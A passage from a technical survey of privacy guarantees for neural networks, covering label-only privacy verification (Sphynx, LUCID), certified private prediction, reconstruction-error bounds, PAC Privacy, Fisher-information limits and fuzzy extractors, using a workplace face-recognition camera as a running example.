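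In the two-neuron network used to explain interval propagation, the scores for the input $(1,\,0.5)$ are the sum and the difference of its two values. An attacker who sees both scores can therefore recover the input exactly, whatever ranges the method computes. But if the network releases only the name, those ranges prove that every input whose values are each within 0.2 of the original values gives "employee 12", so an attacker who sees that name can't rule out any of those inputs.

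Bounds can certify privacy when they prove that many different secrets produce the same output. Researchers in program verification have applied this idea to training sets, where the secret is whether a particular record was included.

### Checking that no single record changes the answer

Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy*, define a property for systems that release only labels. Let $f_D$ be the network trained on dataset $D$, and let $I$ be a set of inputs around a query, which may contain only the query itself. The property holds if some label $y$ satisfies

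$$f_D(x')=f_{D\setminus\{z\}}(x')=y\qquad\text{for every }x'\in I\text{ and every }z\in D$$

The labels for these inputs are then the same whichever single record someone removes before training.

Checking this directly would mean training one extra network for every record. Reshef and colleagues' tool, Sphynx, trains only a sample:

1. It trains 400 networks, each without one randomly chosen record, using the same random seed for all of them.
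2. For each weight, it fits a distribution to the values seen so far and predicts an interval for the networks it hasn't trained.
3. It adds 400 more networks at a time until at least 90% of the intervals have almost stopped changing.
4. It combines the intervals into a "hyper-network", whose weights are ranges instead of numbers, and uses mixed-integer programming to check that every network in those ranges gives the same label throughout $I$.

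Reshef and colleagues tested Sphynx on census, bank marketing and credit card records. The networks were yes-or-no classifiers with two or four hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons and about 80% accuracy. For the smallest census network, Sphynx trained 2,436 networks instead of 32,562, which took 3.3 hours instead of 44.6. It then checked each query in 0.35 seconds instead of 2.7 hours. The method does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the network unchanged.

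In one version of the test, $I$ contains every value of a sensitive attribute, such as sex, with the rest of the record fixed. A positive result then also means that the label doesn't reveal this attribute to someone who knows the rest of the record.

Sphynx's verdicts agreed with the exhaustive check 93.3% of the time. In 1.1% of cases it wrongly declared a query private, and for one combination of network and test this happened 9% of the time. These errors are possible because the hyper-network is a prediction. Sphynx aims for a 90% chance that the hyper-network covers any one unseen network. For the smallest census network, it covered 94.6% of them and missed more than 1,700, any of which might give a different label. The final check is rigorous, but the overall result is strong statistical evidence, not a proof that the property holds for every record.

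### Adding noise only where a label could leak

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, avoid guessing by training all the networks, and their guarantee covers every possible query. The guarantee is individual differential privacy, which requires the usual inequality only between the firm's actual dataset and its neighbours, while ordinary differential privacy requires it between every pair of neighbouring datasets, including ones the firm will never have.

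The LUCID system uses the network's confidence, the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. For each label $c$, it computes a bound $\beta_c$, the highest confidence at which the full network can predict $c$ while some network trained without one record predicts another label. If the confidence is above $\beta_c$, removing a record can't change the predicted label, so LUCID returns that label. Otherwise, it picks a label at random, favouring the predicted one. With two labels, this random choice returns the predicted label 62% of the time at $\varepsilon=1$ and half the time at $\varepsilon=0$.

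LUCID finds $\beta_c$ by branch and bound. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen give an example with four networks, each trained without a different record. A hyper-network covering all four gives a bound of 0.55, which may be too high because it also covers networks that nobody trained. LUCID then groups similar networks and finds a bound of 0.21 for the first three and 0.52 for the fourth. The 0.52 is exact because it comes from a single real network, and the other three can't exceed 0.21, so LUCID stops at $\beta_c=0.52$. This takes three optimisation problems instead of four, and the saving is much larger with thousands of networks. If time runs out, the current bound is still valid, but using it means adding noise to more queries than necessary.

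The table compares accuracy with two training methods that satisfy differential privacy, DP-SGD and ALIBI. A network labelled 2×50 has two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The last column shows the time LUCID took to compute both bounds on a server with 128 processor cores and eight graphics cards.

| Task and network | No protection | LUCID, $\varepsilon=0$ | LUCID, $\varepsilon=1$ | DP-SGD, $\varepsilon=1$ | ALIBI, $\varepsilon=1$ | Hours for LUCID |
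|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking, 4×30 | 99.8% | 94.7% | 95.5% | 49.3% | 95.6% | 0.2 |
| Twitter spam, 2×50 | 89.7% | 89.3% | 89.4% | 51.5% | 87.6% | 5.3 |
| Census income, 2×100 | 83.3% | 80.7% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 81.9% | 8.4 |
| Credit default, 2×50 | 81.9% | 81.7% | 81.8% | 78.5% | 78.6% | 12.3 |

Over all 11 networks, LUCID lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy at $\varepsilon=0$. Running every query through all the networks and adding noise only when they disagree would lose 0.12 points, but each answer would take 25 seconds on average, compared with under a millisecond for LUCID.

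The comparison with DP-SGD makes LUCID look better than it is. Several of the DP-SGD networks hardly learned anything. On the census task, DP-SGD's accuracy was about 76%, the same as always answering "under \$50,000". DP-SGD also protects the released weights, whereas LUCID's guarantee no longer holds if someone steals the network.

LUCID's choice of which queries to add noise to can leak information about the training data. Training without photo 17 would slightly change the model's confidences, and so slightly change which queries get noise. If an attacker receives a random answer to a query that a model trained on the full dataset would answer without noise, they learn that a record is missing. The guarantee doesn't count this leak because it treats the choice of queries as fixed, whatever the training data.

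#### Why stable labels don't stop reconstruction

Both methods compare training with a record to training without it, but a reconstruction attacker wants to know which of several possible values the record has. Suppose a query gets the answer "no" with or without the real photo 17, but would have got "yes" if photo 17 had been any of 40 pictures on the attacker's list of 100. The query passes the test, yet the answer "no" rules out 40 candidates. Ordinary differential privacy limits this leak because its inequality also holds for the datasets in which one of those 40 pictures replaces photo 17.

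These guarantees don't protect a whole class either. The door camera would probably still recognise employee 12 if it were trained without one of the thirty photos, so most clear pictures of them would pass the test and receive their true label. An attacker could use those labels to reconstruct the face.

### Certified private predictions

In *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) aim to make each answer a model gives differentially private in the ordinary sense, an approach called private prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest method writes the answer as 1 or 0, adds Laplace noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$, and reports whether the result is above one half. At $\varepsilon=1$, the noise flips the answer 30% of the time. The noise has to be this strong because the method allows for training sets in which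 a single record decides the answer. According to Sosnin and colleagues, private prediction has in practice given a worse trade-off between privacy and accuracy than private training.

Most answers are much less fragile. Wicker and colleagues use Abstract Gradient Training, which bounds the weights that training could reach if some records changed, to find a number $m$ of additions or removals that can't alter the answer. A method called smooth sensitivity, which Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith published in 2007, then allows less noise for larger $m$. With noise from a Cauchy distribution, the scale is

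$$\frac{6}{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\beta m},\qquad \beta=\frac{\varepsilon}{6}$$

At $\varepsilon=1$, this noise flips the answer 44% of the time if $m=5$, 13% if $m=20$ and 0.1% if $m=50$. Cauchy noise produces large values more often than Laplace noise, so the certificate helps only if it covers at least 13 changes. The 2024 paper has an extra factor of 2 in the exponent. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) omit it when they restate the result in *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning*, and the figures here are also calculated without it.

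The noise scale depends on the private data, so it could leak information about that data in the same way as LUCID's decision. Smooth sensitivity prevents this by limiting how much the scale changes when one record is added or removed. Such a change alters the exact value of $m$ by at most 1 and the scale by a factor of at most $e^{\beta}$, which the privacy proof accounts for.

The computed value of $m$ needs the same property. Soundness alone doesn't guarantee it, although Ghitu and Wicker write that any sound bounds have it. A program could soundly certify 50 changes for one dataset and none for its neighbour, and the different noise levels would then reveal the record. The proof must therefore depend on how a particular algorithm computes its bounds.

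#### Results on scans and film reviews

Wicker and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers and a 100-neuron layer to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans. They treated this training as public, then retrained the last layers on 7,754 private scans of a condition the network hadn't seen. Accuracy on that condition rose from about 60% to as much as 86%. For small $m$, they could certify well over 90% of the test answers. Clipping each gradient value more tightly during training let them certify more answers but made the network less accurate. With the reduced noise, accuracy stayed high at values of $\varepsilon$ up to ten times smaller than the standard method needs.

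In a second test, GPT-2 turned each film review into a list of 768 numbers, and a small network with 100 neurons learned to predict from these lists whether a review was positive. It was right nearly 80% of the time, and some answers had certificates for up to 50 changes. Computing the bounds increased the time for one training run from 25 seconds to 55, and the method needs up to ten runs for different values of $m$. The certificates weakened as training continued.

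A certificate with $m=30$ could cover a patient who contributed thirty scans, so that the answer to someone else's query would be the same without any of them. The door camera's answer "employee 12" can't have such a certificate, because it depends on employee 12's photos.

The privacy budgets of separate answers still add up, as they do for other private prediction services, so the guarantee is weak against an attack that needs thousands of queries.

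#### Releasing the weights

Ghitu and Wicker extend the method to the weights. They bound how far each weight could move if records changed, sum these distances, and add noise in proportion to the total. The result satisfies ordinary differential privacy, so the limit on reconstructing a single record applies even to an attacker who steals the model. With Cauchy noise, $\delta$ is zero, which DP-SGD's Gaussian noise can't achieve, and the limit reduces to $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$.

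So far this works only for very small models. In their main tests, Ghitu and Wicker reduced each input to eight numbers and trained a single linear layer on them. For five classes of handwritten digits, that layer has 45 weights. With Cauchy noise, it matched the accuracy of the model without privacy at $\varepsilon=15$, and a similar model for film reviews did so at $\varepsilon=5$. Allowing a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ brought this down to $\varepsilon=1$, but a comparable DP-SGD model with careful accounting did equally well. Computing the bounds takes roughly ten or more times as much computation as ordinary training.

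As the number of weights grows, the noise increases and the certificate reduces it less. For $p$ weights, the proof requires $\beta\le\varepsilon/(6p)$. A linear layer for the firm's 1,000 names would have 9,000 weights, so at $\varepsilon=1$, $\beta$ could be at most $1/54{,}000$. Even after 30,000 changes, enough to remove every photo, $e^{-\beta m}$ would still be 0.57. The noise would therefore be at least 57% of what would be needed if the entire training set could change.

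### From a Lipschitz bound to a reconstruction error

Bounds computed through the network can directly limit reconstruction of a visitor's private photo. Suppose the door camera turns a photo $x$ into a few hundred numbers $E(x)$, adds Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ to each, and sends the results to a server. If the encoder $E$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, two photos at distance $r$ have encodings at most $Lr$ apart before the noise is added.

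Someone who intercepts the result and wants to know whether the photo was $x$ or $x'$ has to tell two Gaussians apart. The best test draws a boundary halfway between their centres and gives the right answer with probability at most $\Phi(Lr/2\sigma)$. The advantage, meaning the difference between the chances of answering "$x$" when the photo is $x$ and when it is $x'$, is therefore at most

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{Lr}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

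For $L=1$, $r=2$ and $\sigma=2$, this is $2\Phi(0.5)-1\approx0.38$. If both photos are equally likely, the attacker picks the right one at most 69% of the time.

A two-point argument turns this into a limit on reconstruction. The two photos are 2 apart, so a reconstruction less than 1 from the true photo is closer to it than to the other. An attacker who could get that close more than 69% of the time could pick the nearer photo and beat the best possible test. Every reconstruction method therefore has an error of at least 1 at least 31% of the time.

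The same idea limits the average error. For any picture the attacker produces, the distances to $x$ and $x'$ add up to at least $r$, and the test's limited success means that the attacker can't always favour the right one. This gives

$$\text{average error}\;\ge\;\frac r2\,\big(1-\text{advantage}\big)\;\ge\;1\times0.62=0.62$$

Without the encoding, the best guess would have an average error of 1.

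The noise makes an upper bound on the network's outputs useful for privacy. If the program overestimates the Lipschitz constant $L$, the certificate is weaker but still true. Any sound method for bounding $L$ works, including building the encoder so that $L=1$.

#### How much error can this certify?

The prover can choose any two photos the attacker would consider equally plausible. For $L=1$ and $\sigma=2$, photos about 3 apart give the largest certified average error, 0.68. In general the maximum is about $0.34\,\sigma/L$. On a 224 × 224 colour photo, an error of 0.68 spread evenly is less than half a brightness step per value, so the certificate allows a reconstruction that looks perfect. A proof that uses many candidate photos at once can certify more, because the attacker then has to resolve many uncertain details.

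Adding enough noise to hide a face from the attacker also makes the camera unreliable at recognising it. If employee 857's face replaces employee 12's in a tenth of the picture and changes the values there by 0.3, the two photos are about 37 apart. At $\sigma=2$, the theorem does not rule out an attacker who can tell them apart almost perfectly. Limiting the attacker's advantage to 0.38 requires $\sigma\approx37$. But the server receives the same noisy numbers, so it too would confuse these photos at least 31% of the time.

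The noise can therefore hide only details that the server doesn't need, such as the visitor's shirt. An encoder that is barely sensitive to shirts but highly sensitive to faces would suit this. However, a single Lipschitz constant has to be large enough to cover the encoder's sensitivity to faces.

Repeated releases also weaken the protection. If the camera sends the same photo 16 times with fresh noise, averaging reduces $\sigma$ from 2 to 0.5, and the possible advantage for photos at distance 2 rises from 0.38 to 0.95. *Inference Privacy* (2024) proves that differential privacy's rules for later processing and repeated releases also hold for a related definition that protects the query.

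### Choosing the noise after training

*Posthoc privacy guarantees for collaborative inference with modified Propose-Test-Release* (Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach for services in which users encode their data before sending it to an untrusted provider. Earlier work had evaluated such encodings by running reconstruction attacks on them.

A network may have a large Lipschitz constant overall but a small one near a particular photo $x$. Singh and colleagues therefore use local sensitivity, the greatest ratio of output change to input change between $x$ and any photo within distance $R$. They prove that this never exceeds the local Lipschitz constant, which is the greatest such ratio over all pairs of photos in that neighbourhood, not just those that include $x$. Any upper bound on the local constant is therefore also an upper bound on the sensitivity.

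But noise that depends on the private photo can reveal something about it. Propose-Test-Release is a general procedure for handling this problem. *Renyi Differential Privacy of Propose-Test-Release* (2022) describes it for datasets:

1. The program proposes a sensitivity limit $\tau$.
2. It computes how many records would have to change before the sensitivity exceeded $\tau$, and tests privately whether this safety margin is large enough.
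3. If the test succeeds, it releases the answer with noise suited to $\tau$. If not, it uses the much larger noise that would be safe for any dataset.

Singh and colleagues extend the procedure to neural networks. They also examine adversarial representation learning, which trains an encoder against a simulated attacker. On its own, this training is an empirical defence, but if it also lowers the provable sensitivity, the encoder needs less noise for the same guarantee.

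### What noise costs in split networks

*Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference for IoT?* (Ryu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) measures the effect of noise on a network split between a device and a server. The device runs the first one to three convolutional layers, scales the results so that none exceeds a limit $B$ in size, and adds Laplace noise of scale $2B/\varepsilon$ to each. The server retrains the remaining layers to compensate for the noise.

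Ryu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the device's layers and searches for a smooth image whose encoding matches the intercepted one. They tried values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 5,000 and chose the one that worked best for each dataset. The noise that stopped the attack lowered accuracy by 0.5% on house numbers, 2.1% on traffic signs, 5.0% on STL-10 (photos of animals and vehicles) and 12.5% on CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy less when pictures in the same class looked alike, and it was more effective when the device ran fewer layers.

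The stated $\varepsilon$ applies to each number in the encoding, not to a whole photo. The noise is enough to protect one number that can change by $2B$, but a different photo can change every number by that much. For an encoding of 1,000 numbers, the guarantee for the whole photo is therefore $1{,}000\,\varepsilon$. Ryu and colleagues measured the accuracy lost in stopping one attack, which used neither a face generator nor a decoder trained on noisy encodings. Guaranteeing the stated $\varepsilon$ for the whole photo with this method would take 1,000 times as much noise on each number.

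## Can measured information leakage be turned into a proof?

DP-SGD clips every gradient because nobody can calculate a useful limit on how far one record could move an ordinary network's weights. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2023) proposes measuring the effect instead. The method runs the training program many times on random datasets, measures how much the output varies, and adds enough noise to hide the variation. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.

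### From varying outputs to a limit on attackers

The definition resembles reconstruction robustness. A program $M$ processes a secret dataset $X$ drawn from a known distribution, and an attacker with unlimited computing power sees the output. The attacker wins if their guess meets a chosen criterion, such as a small pixel error or the right list of records. Unlike Balle and colleagues' informed attacker, this one knows only the dataset's distribution, not the other training records.

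To protect a network's weights, the firm would take these steps:

1. It chooses the distribution. In Xiao and Devadas's network example, the secret dataset is a random half of a fixed pool of images, and the attacker may know the whole pool.
2. It draws many datasets from this distribution, trains a network on each, and records the weights.
3. It calculates how much the weights vary and which ones vary together.
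4. It chooses Gaussian noise that is larger in the directions where the weights vary more.
5. It draws one more dataset, which is the real secret, trains on it, and releases the weights with the noise added.

The noise caps the mutual information between the secret dataset and the release. If the weights vary in separate directions with variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$, then a cap of $B$ requires noise of variance

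$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\sum_j\sqrt{\lambda_j}}{2B}$$

in direction $i$. For two weights with standard deviations of 3 and 1 and a cap of 0.5 nats, the noise variances are 12 and 4. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

The proof uses the fact that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same covariance. If $\Sigma_M$ is the covariance of the weights and $\Sigma_B$ that of the noise, then for a program with no randomness of its own,

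$$I(X;M(X)+\text{noise})\le\tfrac12\log\det\!\big(I+\Sigma_M\Sigma_B^{-1}\big)$$

In the example the right-hand side is 0.39 nats, safely below the cap.

The cap then limits every attack. The attacker computes a guess from the release, and no computation can add information about the secret. If the best guess without the release succeeds with probability $\kappa$, Xiao and Devadas prove that the attacker's success rate $\gamma$ satisfies

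$$\gamma\log\frac{\gamma}{\kappa}+(1-\gamma)\log\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\kappa}\;\le\;I(X;M(X)+\text{noise})$$

Suppose the attacker would succeed 0.1% of the time without the release, and the cap is 0.5 nats. At $\gamma=12.75\%$ the left-hand side is $0.618-0.118=0.5$, so no attacker can succeed more than about 13% of the time. A simpler formula in the same paper, $\gamma\le\kappa+\sqrt{B/2}$, gives a weaker limit of 50.1%.

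The 13% bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because a release that names one of 1,000 equally likely candidates, and is right 12.75% of the time, contains exactly 0.5 nats of information.

Mutual information is a weaker safeguard when the attacker's baseline success rate is tiny. With a baseline of one in a million, the same cap allows a success rate of about 5%. For example, a release could stay within the cap while revealing the secret completely one time in 28 and nothing otherwise. Differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$ would limit the attacker's success rate to 2.7 in a million.

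### What the simulation proves, and at what cost

The firm can only estimate the true covariance from its simulations. Xiao and Devadas prove that the cap holds at any confidence level the firm chooses, provided the weight vector has a known maximum length and the firm runs enough simulations. To allow for estimation error, the method adds a safety margin to the noise. A smaller margin requires more simulations.

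In their example, they trained a small network with 24,790 weights on random halves of MNIST's 70,000 images and capped the leaked information at 1 nat. Noise with a typical length of 3.7 was enough to meet that cap, and accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.5%. They don't report the number of simulations or a confidence level for this example.

With that many weights, the theorem allows noise this small only if the safety margin is below about $5\times10^{-9}$. The required number of simulations is proportional to the number of weights divided by the square of the margin. For 99.9% confidence and weight vectors of length at most 1, this is about $10^{22}$ training runs, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The 93.5% figure is therefore best read as based on an estimated covariance, with no practical guarantee that the estimate is accurate enough.

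A second algorithm by Xiao and Devadas adds more noise than the first, but it doesn't need more simulations when a model has more weights. To release the average of about 30,000 CIFAR-10 images, it required noise of length 3.94, compared with 0.28 for the first algorithm and 17.7 for a worst-case analysis.

Even if the cap of 1 nat is valid, it doesn't protect each image. A given image had a 50% chance of being in the chosen half, so learning whether it was takes only 0.69 nats, and the release could reveal one image's membership with certainty. If each image entered the training set independently, an attacker guessing the membership of all 70,000 would be right at most 50.3% of the time on average, but that average could include a few people who are completely exposed.

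### Measuring disagreement between networks

Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, avoid the sampling problem by making the list of possible secret datasets short enough to check in full. Each training record is in half of the datasets. Their service secretly picks one dataset at the start and uses it for every answer, releasing predictions but keeping the weights private. It has a network for each dataset and runs every query through all of them, so the covariance of the answers is exact and the certificate has no sampling error.

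The amount of noise needed depends on how much the networks disagree. If they all give the same answer, that answer reveals nothing about which dataset is the secret one, so it needs no noise.

Repeated queries complicate this because the attacker may use the first answer to judge which datasets are more likely, then choose the next query to tell apart those still plausible. Noise calculated from the original probabilities may then be too small. Zhu and colleagues therefore have the service track what the attacker could have inferred so far and recalculate the noise before each answer. They prove that the caps on individual answers then add up to a cap on the total leakage, however the attacker chooses the queries.

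On CIFAR-10, the service reached 87.79% accuracy with leakage capped at $2^{-32}$ nats per answer. After a million answers, an attacker guessing whether a particular image was in the secret dataset would be right at most 51.08% of the time. By the same formula, the limit after the 10,000 queries of a BREP attack is 50.11%. The simple differentially private voting service described earlier could give the firm only 13 useful answers on a total budget of $\varepsilon=8$.

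When the answer is a single number, a cap this small requires noise with a standard deviation about 46,000 times that of the networks' answers. If the networks return plain labels, the service can be reliable only on queries where practically all of them agree.

The service can also label public images to train a new network. Trained on 210,000 labelled ImageNet images, the new network reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The firm could publish this network and allow unlimited queries, and an attacker's chance of correctly guessing whether a record was in the private training data would still be at most 50.49%. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies the approach to text generation and also sets the noise according to how much the models in an ensemble disagree.

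#### A strong certificate that doesn't protect a face

Suppose the firm's pool is its 30,000 employee photos, and the secret is which half trained the camera. Nearly every half contains several photos of employee 12, so nearly every possible camera recognises that employee. Because cameras trained on different halves give similar answers, the service adds little noise and the certificate is strong. But an attacker who has never seen the pool could reconstruct employee 12's face from the answers, because the face is the same whichever half the firm picked.

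Xiao and Devadas argue that an attacker who doesn't know the pool is worse off than one who does. That is true for guessing which records the firm used, but it doesn't limit what the attacker learns about the pool as a whole.

To protect the likeness, the distribution would have to put different people in employee 12's place. The firm would need a realistic distribution over faces, and Xiao and Devadas concede that their method doesn't apply when nobody can simulate the data's source. A face generator could supply the distribution, but the theorem would then hold only for faces drawn from that generator.

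The limit would also be loose. When the attacker has a million equally likely public faces and the camera accepts one stranger in 10,000, the camera's weights reveal about 9.2 nats about which face is employee 12's. The inequality then allows a success rate of 71%, but this attacker succeeds only about 1% of the time.

*PAC to the Future* (2026) combines PAC Privacy with zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. This could help employees who don't trust the firm to add the noise, but it can't show that the firm chose a distribution that covers the harm they care about.

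### What Residual-PAC Privacy changes

The Gaussian formula often overestimates the leak. Suppose the secret is one bit and the output is $+1$ or $-1$, with added noise of standard deviation 0.1. The release can reveal at most 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 2.31 because it treats the output as if it could take any value. *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) proves that the overestimate equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the noisy output and a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, so it is zero only if the noisy output is Gaussian.

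The first corrections leave the noise unchanged and lower the stated leakage. One correction searches for a function whose values on real outputs differ as much as possible from its values on samples from the matching Gaussian. Any function gives a valid lower bound on the overestimate, so a poor search only makes the correction smaller. When the number of samples is limited, the method subtracts an allowance for error from this lower bound, and the result holds with a chosen confidence.

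Their larger change is to measure the uncertainty that remains, which is the conditional entropy $H(X\mid Y)$ of the secret $X$ given the release $Y$. Since $I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$, setting a minimum for the remaining entropy is equivalent to setting a maximum for the leak, for a given secret. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, the initial entropy is 6.91 nats, so capping the leak at 0.5 nats means that at least 6.41 nats must remain.

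To find the smallest noise that leaves this much, Zhang and Vorobeychik set up a game. One player chooses the noise, and the other trains a decoder $\pi$ that assigns probabilities to the possible secrets after seeing the release. The decoder minimises

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log\pi(X\mid Y)\big]$$

With the best possible decoder, this equals the remaining entropy, and the game finds the smallest noise that meets the requirement. A practical version alternates between training the decoder and adjusting the noise. In tests on three image datasets and one of news articles, it gave higher accuracy than the Gaussian methods for the same target.

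An imperfect decoder, however, makes the release look more private than it is, because the decoder's loss is always at least as large as the true remaining entropy. In the example with 1,000 candidates, a decoder that learned nothing would have a loss of 6.91 nats, the same as if nothing had leaked, even if the release contained the secret. The firm would then add too little noise. The theorem is sound, but the practical method relies on one trained decoder, which is the same weakness the purifier has.

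### From remaining entropy to reconstruction error

Entropy can also limit the pixel error of a reconstructed query. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, consider a device that encodes a photo $x$ with $d$ pixel values and sends noisy features $z$ to a server. They prove that the smallest achievable average squared error per pixel value, $\xi$, satisfies

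$$\xi\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\pi e}\exp\!\Big(\frac{2H(x\mid z)}{d}\Big)$$

The attacker may know the encoder and the full distribution of photos. For squared error, the best guess is the average of all photos consistent with the features, weighted by their probability. The remaining error is the spread of those photos around that average. A Gaussian has the most entropy for a given spread, so if the distribution of those photos has high entropy, its spread must be large, and so must the attacker's error.

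Suppose every pixel value is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous values, is then zero. Without any features, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 0.059, while the true minimum is 0.083. If the features reveal one nat per pixel value, the guaranteed error falls to 0.008.

#### The theorem and the training method

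Nobody can calculate $H(x\mid z)$ for real photos. Xia and colleagues write it as $H(x)$ minus the information in the features and then limit that information. They treat the features before noise as a mixture of $k$ Gaussian clusters with shares $\pi_i$ and covariances $\Sigma_i$. If the noise has covariance $\Sigma_p$, the features contain at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i\left(-\log\pi_i+\frac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_i+\Sigma_p|}{|\Sigma_p|}\right)$$

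nats. The first part is the information needed to identify the cluster, and the second limits what the features reveal within it. Training adds this quantity to the loss, which rewards the encoder for making the features within each cluster more alike. MID also penalised mutual information, but its designers had no theorem that turned the penalty into a reconstruction error.

The formula is a valid bound even if the clusters are not Gaussian, provided that a fixed rule sorts the noiseless features into groups and the formula uses each group's true share and covariance. With a single group, it becomes the formula in PAC Privacy. But the training program estimates the shares and covariances from its own images and updates them batch by batch, with no allowance for error.

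The bigger gap is $H(x)$, the entropy of the photos, which Xia and colleagues call intractable and replace with a chosen constant. This doesn't affect training, because a constant has zero gradient, but it means the method never produces a guaranteed minimum error for a particular encoder.

For faces, that minimum might be zero, in which case the theorem is still true but guarantees nothing. If one corner pixel is black in every photo, the differential entropy is minus infinity and so is the exponent in the theorem. The same happens if the photos come from a generator that turns 512 random numbers into 150,528 pixel values, because its images fill no volume in pixel space.

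The reported gains are therefore measurements against two attacks, a trained decoder and a GAN-based method. Xia and colleagues added their loss term to seven existing defences, which raised the average reconstruction error with almost no change in accuracy. Against the decoder, the increase ranged from 12.9% for CIFAR-10 test images to 48.2% for FaceScrub training images. On FaceScrub, the error rose from about 0.007 to 0.010. At 0.010, each reconstructed value typically differs from the original by a tenth of the brightness range. Before the loss term was added, the seven defended networks were already about five percentage points less accurate than the undefended one.

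### Limits from Fisher information

Fisher information measures how sharply the distribution of a release changes when the secret changes slightly. If the release is $E(x)$ plus Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$, and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $E$ with respect to the pixels, the Fisher information is

$$\mathcal I(x)=\frac{J^\top J}{\sigma^2}$$

The Cramér–Rao inequality, a classical result in statistics, turns this into a limit on error. It covers attackers who are unbiased, meaning that their guesses for any given photo average out to that photo. For $d$ pixel values, it gives

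$$\text{average squared error per value}\;\ge\;\frac1d\operatorname{Tr}\mathcal I(x)^{-1}\;\ge\;\frac{d}{\operatorname{Tr}\mathcal I(x)}$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. In the small network that outputs $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, $J^\top J$ is twice the identity matrix. With $\sigma=0.5$, the minimum error is $0.25/2=0.125$. An attacker who adds the two noisy outputs and halves the result to get $x_1$, then does the same with their difference to get $x_2$, has exactly this error.

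Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten proposed Fisher information in 2021 as a measure of what a trained model reveals about its data, and Guo and colleagues related it to reconstruction in private deep learning in 2022. For a training photo, $E$ is the whole training program and $J$ describes how the final weights would change with each pixel. Xiao and Devadas object that Fisher information doesn't show what an attacker can infer. The Cramér–Rao inequality uses it to give a lower bound on an attacker's error, but only if the attacker's estimates are unbiased.

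Real attackers are biased because they use what they know about faces. If both inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an attacker who ignores the release and always answers 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.083, which is below the supposed minimum of 0.125. For an encoder with Lipschitz constant 1 and noise of $\sigma=2$, the inequality gives a minimum squared error of 4 per value, although no guess between 0 and 1 can have a squared error above 1.

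Maeng, Guo and colleagues dealt with biased attackers in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023). They used the van Trees inequality, which adds a term for the attacker's prior $\pi$:

$$\text{average squared error per value}\;\ge\;\frac{d}{\mathbb E[\operatorname{Tr}\mathcal I(x)]+\mathcal J(\pi)}$$

The prior's Fisher information, $\mathcal J(\pi)$, is large when the probability of a photo changes sharply from one photo to the next. In the example with two inputs, suppose the attacker's prior for each input is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation 0.3. The prior contributes $1/0.09\approx11.1$ per value and the release contributes 8, so the minimum error is $1/19.1\approx0.052$. Without the release it would be 0.09. This limit holds for every attacker with this prior, whether or not their estimate is biased.

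Xia and colleagues cite this work among methods that they say do not formally relate leaked information to what the strongest attacker can achieve. The van Trees inequality does relate the two, and it bounds the same squared error as their theorem.

Both results fail for the same kind of prior. The van Trees inequality needs a smooth probability density that falls to zero at its edges. Photos from a generator have no density in pixel space, so the inequality can't certify an error against an attacker who knows the photo came from the generator. Spreading the generator's images out slightly would give them a density, but a narrower spread makes $\mathcal J(\pi)$ larger and brings the certified error closer to zero.

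Measuring $\mathcal I(x)$ on a few photos can also mislead. For example, an encoder could be nearly flat almost everywhere but rise in steep steps, effectively rounding each pixel value to the nearest 0.01. Its derivative is close to zero at most inputs, which suggests no leakage, yet an attacker can recover every pixel value to within 0.005. The average in the inequality includes the steep parts, but a small sample could miss them.

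### Fuzzy extractors for stored faces

Some firms recognise employees with a network trained on other people, rather than training a classifier on the employees themselves. The network turns each employee's photo into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the system stores. At the door, the system compares the visitor's embedding with the stored ones. Anyone who steals the database can feed the embeddings to a decoder and recover the faces.

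Servers normally protect passwords by storing a hash of each one, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Hashing doesn't work directly for faces, because two photos of the same person give slightly different embeddings and therefore completely different hashes. A fuzzy extractor corrects these differences before hashing. At enrolment, it turns the embedding into a secret key and public helper data. It can then use the helper data to reproduce the same key from any later embedding that is close enough to the original, so the server needs to store only the helper data and a hash of the key.

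A three-bit example shows how this works. Suppose the embedding is 110.

1. The system picks one of the codewords 000 and 111 at random, say 111. It stores 001, which marks the positions where the embedding and the codeword differ.
2. A new photo gives 100, with one bit wrong. Flipping the position marked in 001 gives 101.
3. The majority of these bits are 1, so the codeword was 111. Flipping the marked position in 111 recovers 110, from which the system can compute the key.

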